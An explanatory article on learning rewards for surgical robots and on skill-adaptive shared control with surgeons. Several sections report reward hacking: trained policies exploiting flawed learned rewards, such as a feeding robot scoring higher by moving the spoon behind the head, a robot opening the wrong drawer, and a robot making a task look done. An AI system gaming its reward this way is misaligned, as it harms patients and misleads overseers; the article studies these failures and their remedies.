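In *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery*, Karimi, Ho and colleagues (2024) trained a robot for electrocautery, which means cutting tissue with heat from an electric current. Their method needs pairs of recordings and a judgement about which recording in each pair is better, so the demonstrations don't have to be good.

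The reward function $R_\theta$ gives a number to each moment of a recording, based on the position of the instrument and what the camera shows. Adding up these numbers gives the recording's total, $J_\theta$. The software turns the totals of two recordings, $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, into a probability that $\tau_j$ is the better one:

$$P(\tau_j \text{ better}) = \frac{\exp J_\theta(\tau_j)}{\exp J_\theta(\tau_i)+\exp J_\theta(\tau_j)}$$

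Training then adjusts θ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum \log P(\tau_j \text{ better})$$

over all the pairs in which the ranking puts $\tau_j$ first.

Suppose the better recording has a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 2. The formula gives the better recording a probability of $e^3/(e^2+e^3) = 0.73$, and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the totals were swapped, the pair would add 1.31. If the better recording led by 3 points instead of 1, the pair would add only 0.05. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the better recording's total relative to the worse one's.

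The probabilities depend only on the difference between total rewards, so if the recordings are equally long, adding 10 to the reward at every moment changes none of them. Rankings can therefore teach a robot which of two movements is better, but not whether either is good enough. *AirwayView* (2026) describes a robot that steers a small camera through the airways, where one view of a junction may be better than another and still miss a branch. The robot's software learns "better" and "sufficient" as separate outputs.

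### Electrocautery on beef muscle

Karimi and colleagues set up two tasks in a simulator. In the cutting task, a flap of tissue is attached to the surface below at a single point, and the robot has to work out where that point is from the shape of the flap and move its instrument there. The other task has no tissue, only two spheres that the robot has to touch. Training took five steps:

1. The researchers collected views of random scenes from a simulated depth camera, which produces a cloud of points on the visible surfaces. They trained a network to compress each cloud into 256 numbers.
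2. A deliberately poor motion planner generated paths, 900 for the spheres and 1,800 for the tissue.
3. A formula ranked pairs of paths from the same scene.
4. The software fitted the reward function to about 14,000 of these rankings.
5. A policy learned by reinforcement learning to maximise that reward, with 450 simulated robots practising in parallel.

The policy succeeded in about 80% of attempts at both tasks. Policies trained directly on the ranking formula reached 85% and almost 90%, so learning the reward from rankings reduced success only slightly. Karimi and colleagues report improvements of 64.13% on the spheres and 44.70% on the tissue over a policy trained purely by imitation with an equal number of expert demonstrations. Some of this gain probably comes from practice, since the imitating policy learned only from recordings.

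No surgeon ranked any of these paths. The ranking formula was

$$R = \max_{b}\frac{1}{\lVert e-b\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

where $e$ is the position of the instrument, $b$ is an attachment point and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With distances in metres and the constant used for the tissue, a moment at the target is worth 100,000 and a moment one centimetre away about 9,100. The best path is one that gets to the target early and stays there. The formula has no term for what the instrument touches on the way, or for how much tissue it burns.

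The experiment shows that software can recover a simple formula from rankings. Recovering a surgeon's judgement would be harder because surgeons' ratings of the same performance, unlike a formula's, often differ. Surgeons may also care about things the camera doesn't show.

The team then moved the policy to a real robot arm, without further training, and tested it on pieces of beef muscle. The policy generated 200 possible paths, the reward function scored them, and the robot followed the highest-scoring one. Once the tool reached the attachment point, a script moved it from side to side to cut. The robot reached the point and cut through in five of seven trials, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 29% to 96%.

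In the two failures, the tool stopped just short of the target. Real tissue looked different from simulated tissue, so the network that compressed the camera data gave the policy a distorted version of the scene. The learned reward used the same compressed data, so it could not reveal the error.

### A reward function that also grades trainees

A reward function that captures skill should be able to grade people as well as train machines. Ovinnikov, Beuret and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fundamentals of Arthroscopic Surgery Training and beyond*, using a simulator for arthroscopy (keyhole surgery inside a joint). The tasks are to steer the camera to a series of markers and line it up with each one.

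They began with a hand-made reward, a weighted sum of features of the camera's position and movement, and used it to train a virtual agent. They also used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from demonstrations to a reward. A network called a discriminator learns to tell demonstrated movements from the agent's own, by minimising

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log D] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1-D)]$$

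where $D$ is the probability it gives that a movement came from a demonstration. The agent earns reward for movements with a high $D$. As it improves, the discriminator has to find subtler differences, and both continue to train. At the end, the researchers keep the reward function and use it to score recordings of people.

For the task of looking around with an angled camera, they scored two expert practitioners and three novices:

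| Performer | Learned reward | Hand-made reward | Average trajectory length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual agent | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1,601 |
| Expert 1 | 0.732 | 0.742 | 1,822 |
| Expert 2 | 0.720 | 0.729 | 1,929 |
| Novice 1 | 0.617 | 0.634 | 2,579 |
| Novice 2 | 0.518 | 0.529 | 3,314 |
| Novice 3 | 0.374 | 0.384 | 4,291 |

The learned reward correctly ranked both experts above all three novices, but so did trajectory length, the simulator's standard measure. The hand-made reward gave nearly the same scores as the learned one, which is expected because the demonstrations in the main experiments came from an agent trained on the hand-made reward. This also explains the virtual agent's near-perfect score, so that score is poor evidence that the agent operates better than the experts.

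A test on line tracing is more informative because the reward came from recordings of people using a keyboard and mouse. The researchers defined three skill levels by how much of the task people completed, and the average scores correctly fell with skill, from 0.79 to 0.30 to 0.17. The weakest performances also had the shortest trajectories, presumably because people left much of the task undone, so ranking by short trajectories would have put them first.

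The last test used a simulated tour of the abdomen with a camera. The team derived the reward from the ten recordings that the simulator's own score rated highest, then applied it to 100 recordings. The reward's correlation with the distance the camera travelled had a magnitude of 0.73 to 0.82, but its correlation with a safety measure, based on the camera's distance from the nearest anatomy, was only about 0.25. Much like the score that favoured the path beside the vessel, this reward would give a robot a strong incentive to control how far it moves but only a weak one to keep clear of anatomy.

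One of the two methods also produced a reward that correlated negatively with distance (−0.82), while the other method's reward correlated positively (0.73). Someone grading trainees could notice this and reverse the scale. A robot trained to maximise each reward without that correction would presumably learn to take short paths from the first and long paths from the second.

Ovinnikov and colleagues consider it an open question how to validate learned rewards, because no single measure captures everything that matters about a performance. They suggest having an independent expert grade the recordings on a standard form such as GEARS.

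### Recording the phase instead of an overall rating

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, could replace the human judge. In *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation*, Liuchen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of answer is most useful for training the robot.

Suppose a robot lifts a needle at step 40 of a 75-step attempt and drops it at step 60. If the robot is rewarded only for complete success, this attempt gets the same reward as one in which it never touches the needle. Rating the whole attempt 0.5 is better, but this gives the drop as much credit as the lift.

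Instead, the researchers had the model, GPT-5.4, look at a storyboard of each attempt and report the furthest phase the robot reached and when it first got there. For needle picking, the phases are approach, contact or grasp, lift, and stable success. The software then adds credit around that moment:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \frac{g_k}{|W|} \quad \text{for } t \text{ in } W$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $g_k$ is the total credit for phase *k*, and *W* is a window of ten steps either side of the arrival. A lift is worth 0.55, so in the example each of the 21 steps from 30 to 50 gets about 0.026, and the drop gets nothing. Training also practises on these steps more often, and copies the actions nearest the moment of arrival most closely.

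This method reached a mean success rate of 75.2% on five simulated tasks, including moving pegs and pulling gauze. The rate was 52.1% with a reward based on an older image-and-text model, 35.0% with one learned from pairwise comparisons, 27.9% with one learned from overall ratings, and 12.3% with one given only for complete success.

The gap between 75.2% and 27.9% exaggerates the benefit of recording phases, because the methods also differed in how they used the feedback in training. In a fairer comparison, GPT-5.4 labelled the same images with either a single score or a phase and time, with everything else unchanged. Mean success was 76.8% with the single score and 84.2% with the phase and time, a gain of 7.4 percentage points. Most of that gain came from one task, inserting a shunt, where success rose by 20 points. On the other four tasks it rose by between 3.4 and 5.4 points.

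When the robot gets credit matters, as well as which phase it gets credit for. In needle picking, the full method had a success rate of 86.8%, compared with 56.2% for a version that gave credit for reaching a phase without linking it to the moment the robot got there. When a real robot arm had to pick up a block, the full method succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. A version that scored every frame separately succeeded in 11, and one that spread the credit over the whole attempt succeeded in 6.

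GPT-5.4 named the right phase in only 33% to 58% of simulated attempts, depending on the task, though it was within one phase of it in 73% to 91%. With perfect phase labels, the success rate would have been 88.6% instead of 75.2%.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) warns that when a vision-language model wrongly reports success, a policy can learn to seek out states that merely look successful to the model. Liuchen and colleagues largely avoided this by applying the model only to a fixed set of 960 recordings before training began. Because the model never scored the robot's new movements, the robot could not learn which ones it would wrongly rate as successful. They also judged the finished policies by task completion rather than by the model's scores.

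The method still depends on good recordings. The 960 attempts came from robots that had trained on a detailed hand-made reward. In a separate experiment, mean success fell from 84.8% to 33.7% when the attempts came from untrained robots. The phases also describe only progress, so if the robot dragged the needle through tissue before lifting it, the record would still be "lift".

### When a good judge of recordings is a bad target

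In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues learned rewards for three simulated tasks, using the same ranking loss as Karimi and colleagues. (Daniel Brown worked on both papers.) For each task, they trained the reward on over 52,000 ranked pairs, then tested it on pairs left out of training.

| Task | Unseen pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
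|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding robot shows what went wrong. Let *d* be the distance in centimetres from the spoon to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. A sensible reward is $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward relied on something close to $-d$, which gives the same values as $-|d|$ when the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in nearly all the recordings. But when the spoon is 10 cm behind the mouth, $-|d|$ is −10 and $-d$ is +10, so under $-d$ moving the spoon past the person's head scores better than feeding them.

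The ranking test could not reveal this because its pairs came from the same kind of recordings as the training pairs. Training then led the robot into situations where the two formulas differ. The resulting policy scored more than twice as high under the learned reward as a policy that fed people properly.

A learned score's accuracy on recordings therefore does not reliably predict how well the robot will perform. Karimi and colleagues' reward functions ranked only 87% and 77% of unseen pairs correctly, but the policies trained on them succeeded about 80% of the time. The ranking formula was simple, and the random paths covered the workspace on all sides of the target.

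The best recent evidence comes from a real robot and a drawer. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a model that scores a robot's performance from images and an instruction. They trained in simulation, then ran 120 trials on a real robot arm for each version:

| Trained on | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer further |
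|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer, the robot succeeded more often, but it also opened the wrong drawer nearly three times as often, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result. Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with a strength β. The ideal policy under that penalty makes each possible attempt more or less common according to its score *r*:

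$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. In the simulator, the starting policy opened the right drawer 17% of the time, with an average score of 0.64, and the wrong one 14% of the time, with an average of 0.61. The remaining 69% of attempts mostly achieved little and averaged about 0.18. If every attempt had its group's average score and β were 0.5, success would rise to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%. Both grow at the expense of the feeble attempts, even though the wrong drawer never scores higher than the right one on average.

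Robometer looks accurate for the same reason. On the starting policy's attempts, its AUC for telling successes from failures was 0.85, but most of the failures were feeble and easy to spot. Its AUC for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.54, barely better than chance.

Optimising the learned score harder can make the robot perform worse. In a restricted version of the experiment, where training could only choose among 24 settings of a fixed policy, one run raised the average Robometer score from 0.30 to 0.79. Successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

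An assessment model might well give a high score to a robot that neatly clips the wrong duct, because the recordings used to train such models include very few skilful performances of the wrong task.

Some learned rewards also lead to policies that score well but rarely succeed. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to close a microwave, using a reward model that estimates progress from images. The robot learned to make the task look further along than it was. In the 20% of evaluations during training with the highest model scores, the true success rate was 0.5%.

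Their alternative scores the movement instead of the scene. A network trained on successful demonstrations predicts how the image should change over the next half second, and the reward compares the actual change with this prediction in both direction and size. Moving the wrong way, stalling and overshooting all lower the score. The top-scoring evaluations with this reward had a success rate of 100%, but the test covered only two simple tasks. Because the reward is based on what successful demonstrators would do next, it may also penalise a good movement that none of them made.

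### Staying close to the demonstrations

In the drawer experiment, keeping the robot close to movements that people have shown to be safe, by using a larger β or ending training early, only slowed the problem. In one set of runs, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7 percentage points after 10 rounds of training and by 3.8 points after 40. Successes had risen by 1.1 and 8.4 points, so stopping after 10 rounds would also have given up most of the benefit.

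Distance from the starting policy was also a poor guide to danger. Policies trained on Robometer and on true completion moved about equally far from the starting policy, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.2 points with Robometer and by 1.9 with true completion.

Keeping the robot close to its starting policy failed here because that policy already opened the wrong drawer fairly often. This constraint should work better against errors like the feeding robot's, where the spoon goes somewhere that almost no recording does. Engineers building a surgical robot therefore need to know what the starting policy gets wrong before they rely on staying close to it for safety. Even then, a robot that has to stay close to its demonstrations can't improve on them much, and improving on them was the main reason to use a reward.

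*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that language models kept closer to a reference model in initial training could exploit a flawed reward more when they continued learning later. Nobody has shown this in surgical robots, but the finding is a reason to repeat safety tests whenever a robot resumes training.

### Penalising uncertainty

Another approach is to train several reward models and trust their scores less when they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

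Suppose three models score a risky shortcut at 92, 90 and 40, and a safe path at 87, 86 and 85. The safe path has the higher average, 86 to 74, and the higher minimum, 85 to 40. The penalty works because one model gave the shortcut a low score. If all three models had learned from recordings without any risky shortcuts, they might score the shortcut at 92, 91 and 93, and the robot would take it under any of the three rules.

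*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models with similar results on their training data can give very different scores once a policy moves away from that data, which is why disagreement between them is useful. But in the drawer experiment, a second model, RoboReward-8B, made the same mistake as Robometer. It gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.95, the same as successes, so combining the two models would probably not have helped.

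Uncertainty may be more useful for deciding when a robot should stop. In both failures that Karimi and colleagues reported on beef, the network compressed the camera data poorly. Software can measure this during an operation by reconstructing the scene from the compressed numbers and comparing it with the original camera data. If the difference is too large, the robot could stop and hand over to the surgeon. This check would catch unfamiliar scenes, but not a wrong target in a familiar one.

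### New labels and a corrected reward

The most direct remedy is to show people what the robot has learned to do and ask them to judge it. For the feeding robot, a few rankings that mark a spoon behind the head as worse than a spoon at the mouth would supply the information its reward lacked. Tien and colleagues recommend asking people for such judgements repeatedly and using recordings that cover more situations.

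Luo and colleagues tested something similar, using labels from the simulator instead of people. They trained a small classifier to recognise success from 384 labelled attempts, many by policies already trained on a learned reward or on true task completion. Training a policy on this classifier's output raised its success rate by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Training the same starting policy on Robometer raised its success rate by 8.4 points and its rate of wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points.

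In surgery, experts would have to supply many of these labels. A single training run in the drawer experiment involved 5,040 attempts, which would take a surgeon 168 hours to label at two minutes each. Luo and colleagues therefore propose a check before training that needs only 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy. Labelling these would take up to about 17 hours at the same rate. Someone labels each attempt as a success, a plausible-looking failure or another kind of failure, and the reward model scores them all. If the plausible-looking failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make these failures more common.

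The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube and could stack a similar one by mistake. The check flagged one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training then raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The main limitation is that people have to think of the relevant failure in advance, and it has to occur often enough under the starting policy to measure.

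It isn't obvious which attempts people should label. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an experiment with language models in which choosing the outputs that several reward models disagreed on most did no better than choosing at random. Labels that record only which of two attempts a person prefers are also ambiguous and noisy, according to *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). For example, a surgeon who prefers a slow, clean stitch to a quick one because the quick one tore the tissue slightly gives the same label as a surgeon who just disliked the angle of the needle.

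The drawer team also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the software puts every object not named in the instruction back where it started, redraws the scene and scores the new images with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then adds nothing to the score. On the real robot, wrong-drawer failures dropped from 24.2% to 10.8%, while the success rate stayed about the same.

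For surgery, this reward would need a separate penalty for damage, which the software would have to calculate before it resets the scene. Putting the other objects back removes the reward for disturbing them, but it also removes any sign that the robot did so. If a robot clipped the right duct but tore the liver on the way, the redrawn image would show an intact liver.

### Measuring the result separately

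Whatever the reward, someone has to check the trained robot with a measure that wasn't used in training. Such checks revealed the failures in the feeding, drawer and microwave experiments. A separate measure can show when a rising score isn't progress, but it doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

The drawer experiment showed that the success rate alone is not enough, so the evaluation also has to count specific kinds of harm. For a stitching robot, these might include stitches in the wrong structure, torn tissue and excessive force, even in attempts that end with a good stitch.

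The measure used to evaluate the robot also has to stay separate from training and selection. If engineers train fifty versions of a robot and keep the one whose stitches withstand the most pressure, they have optimised for pressure, even though it was never part of the reward. They would then need a different test, on new tissue, to find out how good the chosen version is.

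## Robots that adjust their help to the surgeon's estimated skill

In shared control, the surgeon operates and the robot contributes to the movement, whereas a robot trained to maximise a learned score moves by itself. A skill score can set how much the robot contributes. A beginner would get a lot of help and an expert very little, because the forces that steady a beginner get in an expert's way. The danger is that an expert may move differently for a good reason and the software may mistake this for a lack of skill.

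### How the score sets the robot's share

In the simplest version, the instrument follows a weighted blend of the surgeon's command and the robot's. The skill score can set the robot's share, α, with a formula such as

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\max}(1-s)$$

Here *s* is the estimated probability that the surgeon is skilled, and $\alpha_{\max}$ is the largest share the robot may take. Suppose $\alpha_{\max}$ is 0.5, the surgeon moves 4 mm left, and the robot's planned motion is 1 mm right. If *s* is 0.9, the robot's share is 0.05 and the instrument moves 3.75 mm left. If *s* is 0.2, the robot's share is 0.4 and the instrument moves 2 mm left.

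Many systems use haptic guidance instead. Motors in the hand controllers push the surgeon's hand towards the movement the robot would make, and the score sets how hard they push. The surgeon can feel this force and resist it, whereas a blend changes the instrument's movement without the surgeon feeling any force.

### Experiments with adaptive help

*Skill-based human–robot cooperation in tele-operated path tracking* (Enayati, Ferrigno and De Momi, 2017) tested guidance that depends on the user's skill in a simple task, tracing curved paths on a silicone phantom with a remote-controlled robot arm. Seven engineering students practised for seven days, and the software learned to distinguish their attempts on the first day from those on the last. It estimated four abilities separately, because a person's movements may be accurate but jerky.

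Each estimate controlled one kind of help. The robot could push the hand towards the path with up to 3 newtons (roughly the weight of 300 grams), resist fast movements with up to 1 newton, or push the tool out of the tissue with up to 2 newtons. It could also help people who had run out of room to move the controller.

Twelve new novices and six of the trained students then traced two new paths, three times each without help. Six of the novices and all the trained students repeated this with help based on their scores, while the other novices repeated it without help. These are the median errors, measured as the root-mean-square distance from the path:

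| Group | Path 1, first three attempts | Path 1, last three | Path 2, first three | Path 2, last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, then helped | 2.5 mm | 1.2 mm | 3.0 mm | 1.3 mm |
| Novices, never helped | 3.2 mm | 2.5 mm | 3.3 mm | 2.9 mm |
| Trained students, then helped | 1.4 mm | 1.3 mm | 1.7 mm | 1.3 mm |

With help, the novices' results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the trained students, though the novices did not get significantly faster. The trained students received weaker forces and did not improve significantly.

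This is good evidence that guidance helps novices, but little evidence about whether the help should depend on skill, because no group received full-strength help regardless of its scores. Enayati and colleagues accept that such help might have improved accuracy as much or more. They argue for adapting the help because experts are sensitive to anything that interferes with their movements. The software scored people on complete attempts and then fixed the level of help, so the level never changed in the middle of a movement.

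Ershad, Rege and Majewicz Fey (2021), in *Adaptive Surgical Robotic Training Using Real-Time Stylistic Behavior Feedback Through Haptic Cues*, changed the help during the movement. Their software judged the person's style every 0.12 seconds, using pairs of adjectives such as "smooth" and "rough" or "deliberate" and "wavering". It had learned to do this from JIGSAWS recordings, which crowd workers had labelled by watching the videos. When it detected poor style, a hand-held device applied a force calculated from the person's recent movement, without using an ideal path.

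Twenty-one people, in three groups of seven, steered a simulated needle to targets. One group felt a spring-like force, another a damping force, and the third a combination. The spring-force group moved fastest but found the force unpleasant and the task more demanding.

The effect on style is less clear. The abstract reports that the spring force significantly improved four of the six styles, but the results section lists average improvements in only three. Fluidity was best with no force. Ershad and colleagues did not test people after removing the forces, so it is unknown whether people learned to move better or did so only while the device corrected them.

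### Whether the benefit lasts without the help

A trainee who practises with guidance may learn to rely on it. Oquendo, Coad and colleagues (2023), in *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification*, tested this with 40 novices, of whom 38 completed the study. Using a da Vinci console, they moved a virtual ring along a curved wire without touching it. One group practised with a force that pushed the hand towards the right position:

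$$F = k\,(p_{\text{ideal}} - p) - d\,\dot p$$

where *p* is the hand's position, and *k* and *d* set the strength of the pull and the damping. For a second group the researchers made both constants negative, so the force pushed the hand further off course and exaggerated every error. A third group practised with no force.

Participants first made five attempts without force, then trained for four days. On the fifth day they all worked without force, and the researchers compared their last five attempts. The main measure was time multiplied by path error, so participants could not score well by being fast but careless.

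The guided group did best throughout training but worst on the final day, when it did significantly worse than the group that had practised without force (*p* = 0.034). The error-amplifying group had the best final score, but its lead was not significant. All three groups had improved since the first day, by amounts that did not differ significantly. The result therefore gives reason for caution about guidance but does not prove that it prevents learning.

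The study also gives some support for matching help to skill. Among the guided trainees, those who started with poor combined scores tended to finish with better scores than those who started with good ones. The opposite was true in the group without force. Oquendo and colleagues suggest that weaker trainees may use guidance to learn the task, while stronger trainees may just rely on it.

*Implementation and Assessment of an Augmented Training Curriculum for Surgical Robotics* (Rota, Fan and De Momi, 2025) reports a more encouraging result, but from only eight novices. Four practised simple exercises with haptic help for four days, and the other four practised without it. After two days off, all eight tried, without help, four new tasks that resembled real operations. The median score of the group that had trained with help was 21.5% higher than the other group's in liver resection, 13.1%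 higher in thymus removal and 8.4% higher in suturing, but 2.7% lower in kidney removal.

Rota and colleagues reported no significance tests for these differences, and with four people in each group, one talented novice could account for them. The score is also partly circular, because people can raise it by moving the way the guidance would push them. In the thymus and kidney tasks, 40% of the score depends on the guidance force, which the software calculates from the instrument's distance to a target or obstacle.

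The two studies may be compatible. Oquendo and colleagues used one strong guiding rule and tested people on the task they had practised, while Rota and colleagues used several kinds of help and tested people on new tasks. Adapting the help as people improve is the usual proposal for avoiding dependence, but neither study did this. *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 study that did. Eight novices whose help adapted to their performance learned faster than eight without help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

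### When a surgeon slows down for a good reason

Moving differently from an expert is usually a mistake in a training exercise, but it may be the right thing to do in an operation. For example, a small vessel may start to bleed near where an experienced surgeon is stitching. The surgeon stops the stitch and keeps one instrument pressed on the vessel, while making short, hesitant movements with the other to clear the blood and find the source.

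An assessment model that works from motion has no record of the bleeding. The recording contains a long pause, a needle that has stopped progressing, and a series of small corrections, all of which are common in novices. Suppose the estimate *s* drops from 0.9 to 0.2, so the robot's share rises from 0.05 to 0.4. The robot is still planning the next stitch and wants to move the pressing instrument towards it at 5 mm per second. The surgeon is holding still, so the instrument moves at

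$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 5 = 2\ \text{mm per second}$$

After three seconds the instrument has slid 6 mm, probably off the vessel. With the original share of 0.05, it would have slid less than 1 mm. To keep it still, the surgeon now has to pull back at 3.3 mm per second while trying to stop the bleeding.

Haptic guidance may be gentler here, depending on its design. The path guidance that Enayati and colleagues used applies no force while the hand is still, so it would not drag the surgeon off the vessel. But if the surgeon moved quickly off the planned path to reach a second bleed, the guidance would resist.

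Slowing down like this is part of being an expert. For *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) interviewed 28 surgeons and watched five of them or their colleagues perform 29 operations on the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. At critical moments, surgeons moved from routine work into a more effortful state, and sometimes they stopped altogether. Errors and near misses followed when surgeons failed to make this change, a failure the researchers call drifting. *'Slowing Down When You Should'* (Moulton, Regehr and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes planned moments of slowing down, such as when tying the vessels at the top of the thyroid, from responses to surprises.

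The term "slowing down" is slightly misleading, because Patient Safety Solutions' *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010) points out that the surgeon's attention changes but their hands may not slow noticeably. A model that scores motion may therefore wrongly give a low score to a surgeon who pauses to think and a high score to one who moves smoothly but misses a warning sign.

However, a skill score that falls during a bleed could be correct, and the surgeon might need more help. Bleeding is stressful, and *The effects of stress on surgical performance*, a systematic review, found that acute stress worsened technical skills in all the simulator studies it covered. Instruments travelled further and moved more jerkily, and several studies found poorer tissue handling and more errors. In one study, novices who reported more stress took longer to find and control unexpected bleeding.

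Even if the score is correct, giving this robot a larger share of control makes things worse, because it is still planning a stitch. The score estimates how much help the surgeon needs, not whether the robot can provide it. Damping a tremor or holding a suction tube where the surgeon puts it, for example, would be useful here, because neither depends on predicting what the surgeon will do next.

### Making the robot's share safer

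One improvement is to reduce the robot's contribution as confidence in its prediction of the surgeon's intent falls. *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025) describes a stitching system that does this and also limits the robot's help to certain directions. For example, while the surgeon positions the needle, the robot helps only with the height above the tissue.

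A designer could combine this with the skill score:

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\max}\,(1-s)\,c$$

where *c* is the robot's confidence, from 0 to 1. If *c* falls to 0.1 when the bleeding starts, the robot's share is 0.04 even with *s* at 0.2. This works only if the software recognises that the situation is unfamiliar. A model that has seen thousands of stitches and no bleeding may remain confident that the surgeon is about to continue the stitch.

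A second option is to change the robot's share slowly. If the software averages *s* over 30 minutes, one minute at 0.2 lowers the average from 0.9 to about 0.88, and the robot's share rises only from 0.05 to 0.06. Averaging also reduces the effect of ordinary errors. A model that misjudged an expert in 5% of two-second windows would make 180 mistakes in two hours of operating. However, averaging also prevents the robot from responding quickly when a surgeon really does get into difficulty.

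It may be best for the robot to give up control immediately and without asking, but to take more only when the surgeon accepts an offer of help. A surgeon dealing with a bleed could then ignore the offer. Surgeons who don't realise they need help would benefit less, but a trainee usually has a supervisor who could accept the offer for them.

The software's model of the person can also be wrong in ways unrelated to skill. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) warns that help based on an inaccurate model may come at the wrong time or be too strong. For example, in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) trained robots in simulation to steer an instrument around an obstacle together with a stand-in for the human. The stand-in was either a simple rule-based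 controller or a policy that learned alongside the robot.

Two people then worked with the trained robots. The robots trained with the learned partner pushed against the people's commands more, while those trained with the simple controller were faster and succeeded in every recorded trial. The robots and their learned partner had probably adapted to each other in ways that did not suit real people, though two operators are too few to be sure.

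Before building a robot that acts on skill scores, researchers could test whether the assessment model mistakes a surgeon's deliberate slowing for low skill. The Moulton Lab has asked ten expert surgeons to think aloud while watching videos of gallbladder removal, to identify the moments that call for slowing down. With similar labels on operations that also have motion data, researchers could check whether the model's score drops at those moments. If it does, the model should not set the robot's share of control during an operation, even if it grades trainees well.

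### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Surgeons' dependence on a robot's help matters when the robot fails, or when a surgeon moves to a hospital without one. The best clinical evidence on such dependence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. This evidence is only a partial guide, because the AI helps doctors notice polyps rather than move instruments.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of colonoscopies performed without AI. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so changes in the patients or the season could explain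 part of the drop, as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI did not differ significantly. Experienced doctors' results did not change significantly either. Their odds ratio for the last period compared with the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is compatible with a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish study's estimate of 0.69.

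The Norwegian trial also gives fairly clear support for assistance, since the least experienced doctors gained most while the AI was on, and their patients benefited whether or not the doctors learned anything. Hospitals that use skill-dependent robots could guard against dependence by scheduling some work without help, on simulators or in easier operations, and checking that surgeons' unassisted results do not get worse.

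### Handover, displays and the right to override

A robot's help can also cause trouble when it stops suddenly. In the earlier example, the surgeon pulls back at 3.3 mm per second to cancel the robot's share of the movement. If the robot shuts down and its share drops to zero at once, nothing offsets the surgeon's pull, and the instrument starts sliding backward at 3.3 mm per second. If the surgeon takes half a second to react, the instrument moves about 1.7 mm.

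Fading the robot's share out over a second would give the surgeon time to adjust. But if the robot is shutting down because its commands are wrong, a fade keeps them active for longer. With a starting share of 0.4 and a faulty command of 5 mm per second, the instrument would move another 1 mm during the fade. Designers therefore need a gradual fade for when the robot's estimates are uncertain and an immediate cut for when its commands are dangerous. Keeping the robot's share small makes both kinds of handover easier.

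The surgeon also has to know what the robot is contributing. A useful display would show the robot's current share and its planned movement, like the planned path on the console in Padoy and Hager's system. The skill score is less useful during an operation. A surgeon dealing with a bleed can't use a novice rating, and Moulton and colleagues found that surgeons remove distractions at such moments. After the operation, separate estimates like those of Enayati and colleagues could help with training.

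Displays can also change what people aim for. In the ring exercise, the ring turned from red to yellow as it approached the right position, and Oquendo and colleagues suspect that some trainees stopped improving once the ring looked yellow enough.

Surgeons need a way to switch off the help instantly, such as a pedal, and guiding forces should be weak enough to push through. The ability to override the robot can't depend on the skill score, because the surgeon needs it most when the score is wrong. This lets a poor surgeon reject good help, but if the surgeon is a trainee, a supervisor can step in. Other surgeons can see bleeding that the software may not detect, which is a strong reason to let them decide.

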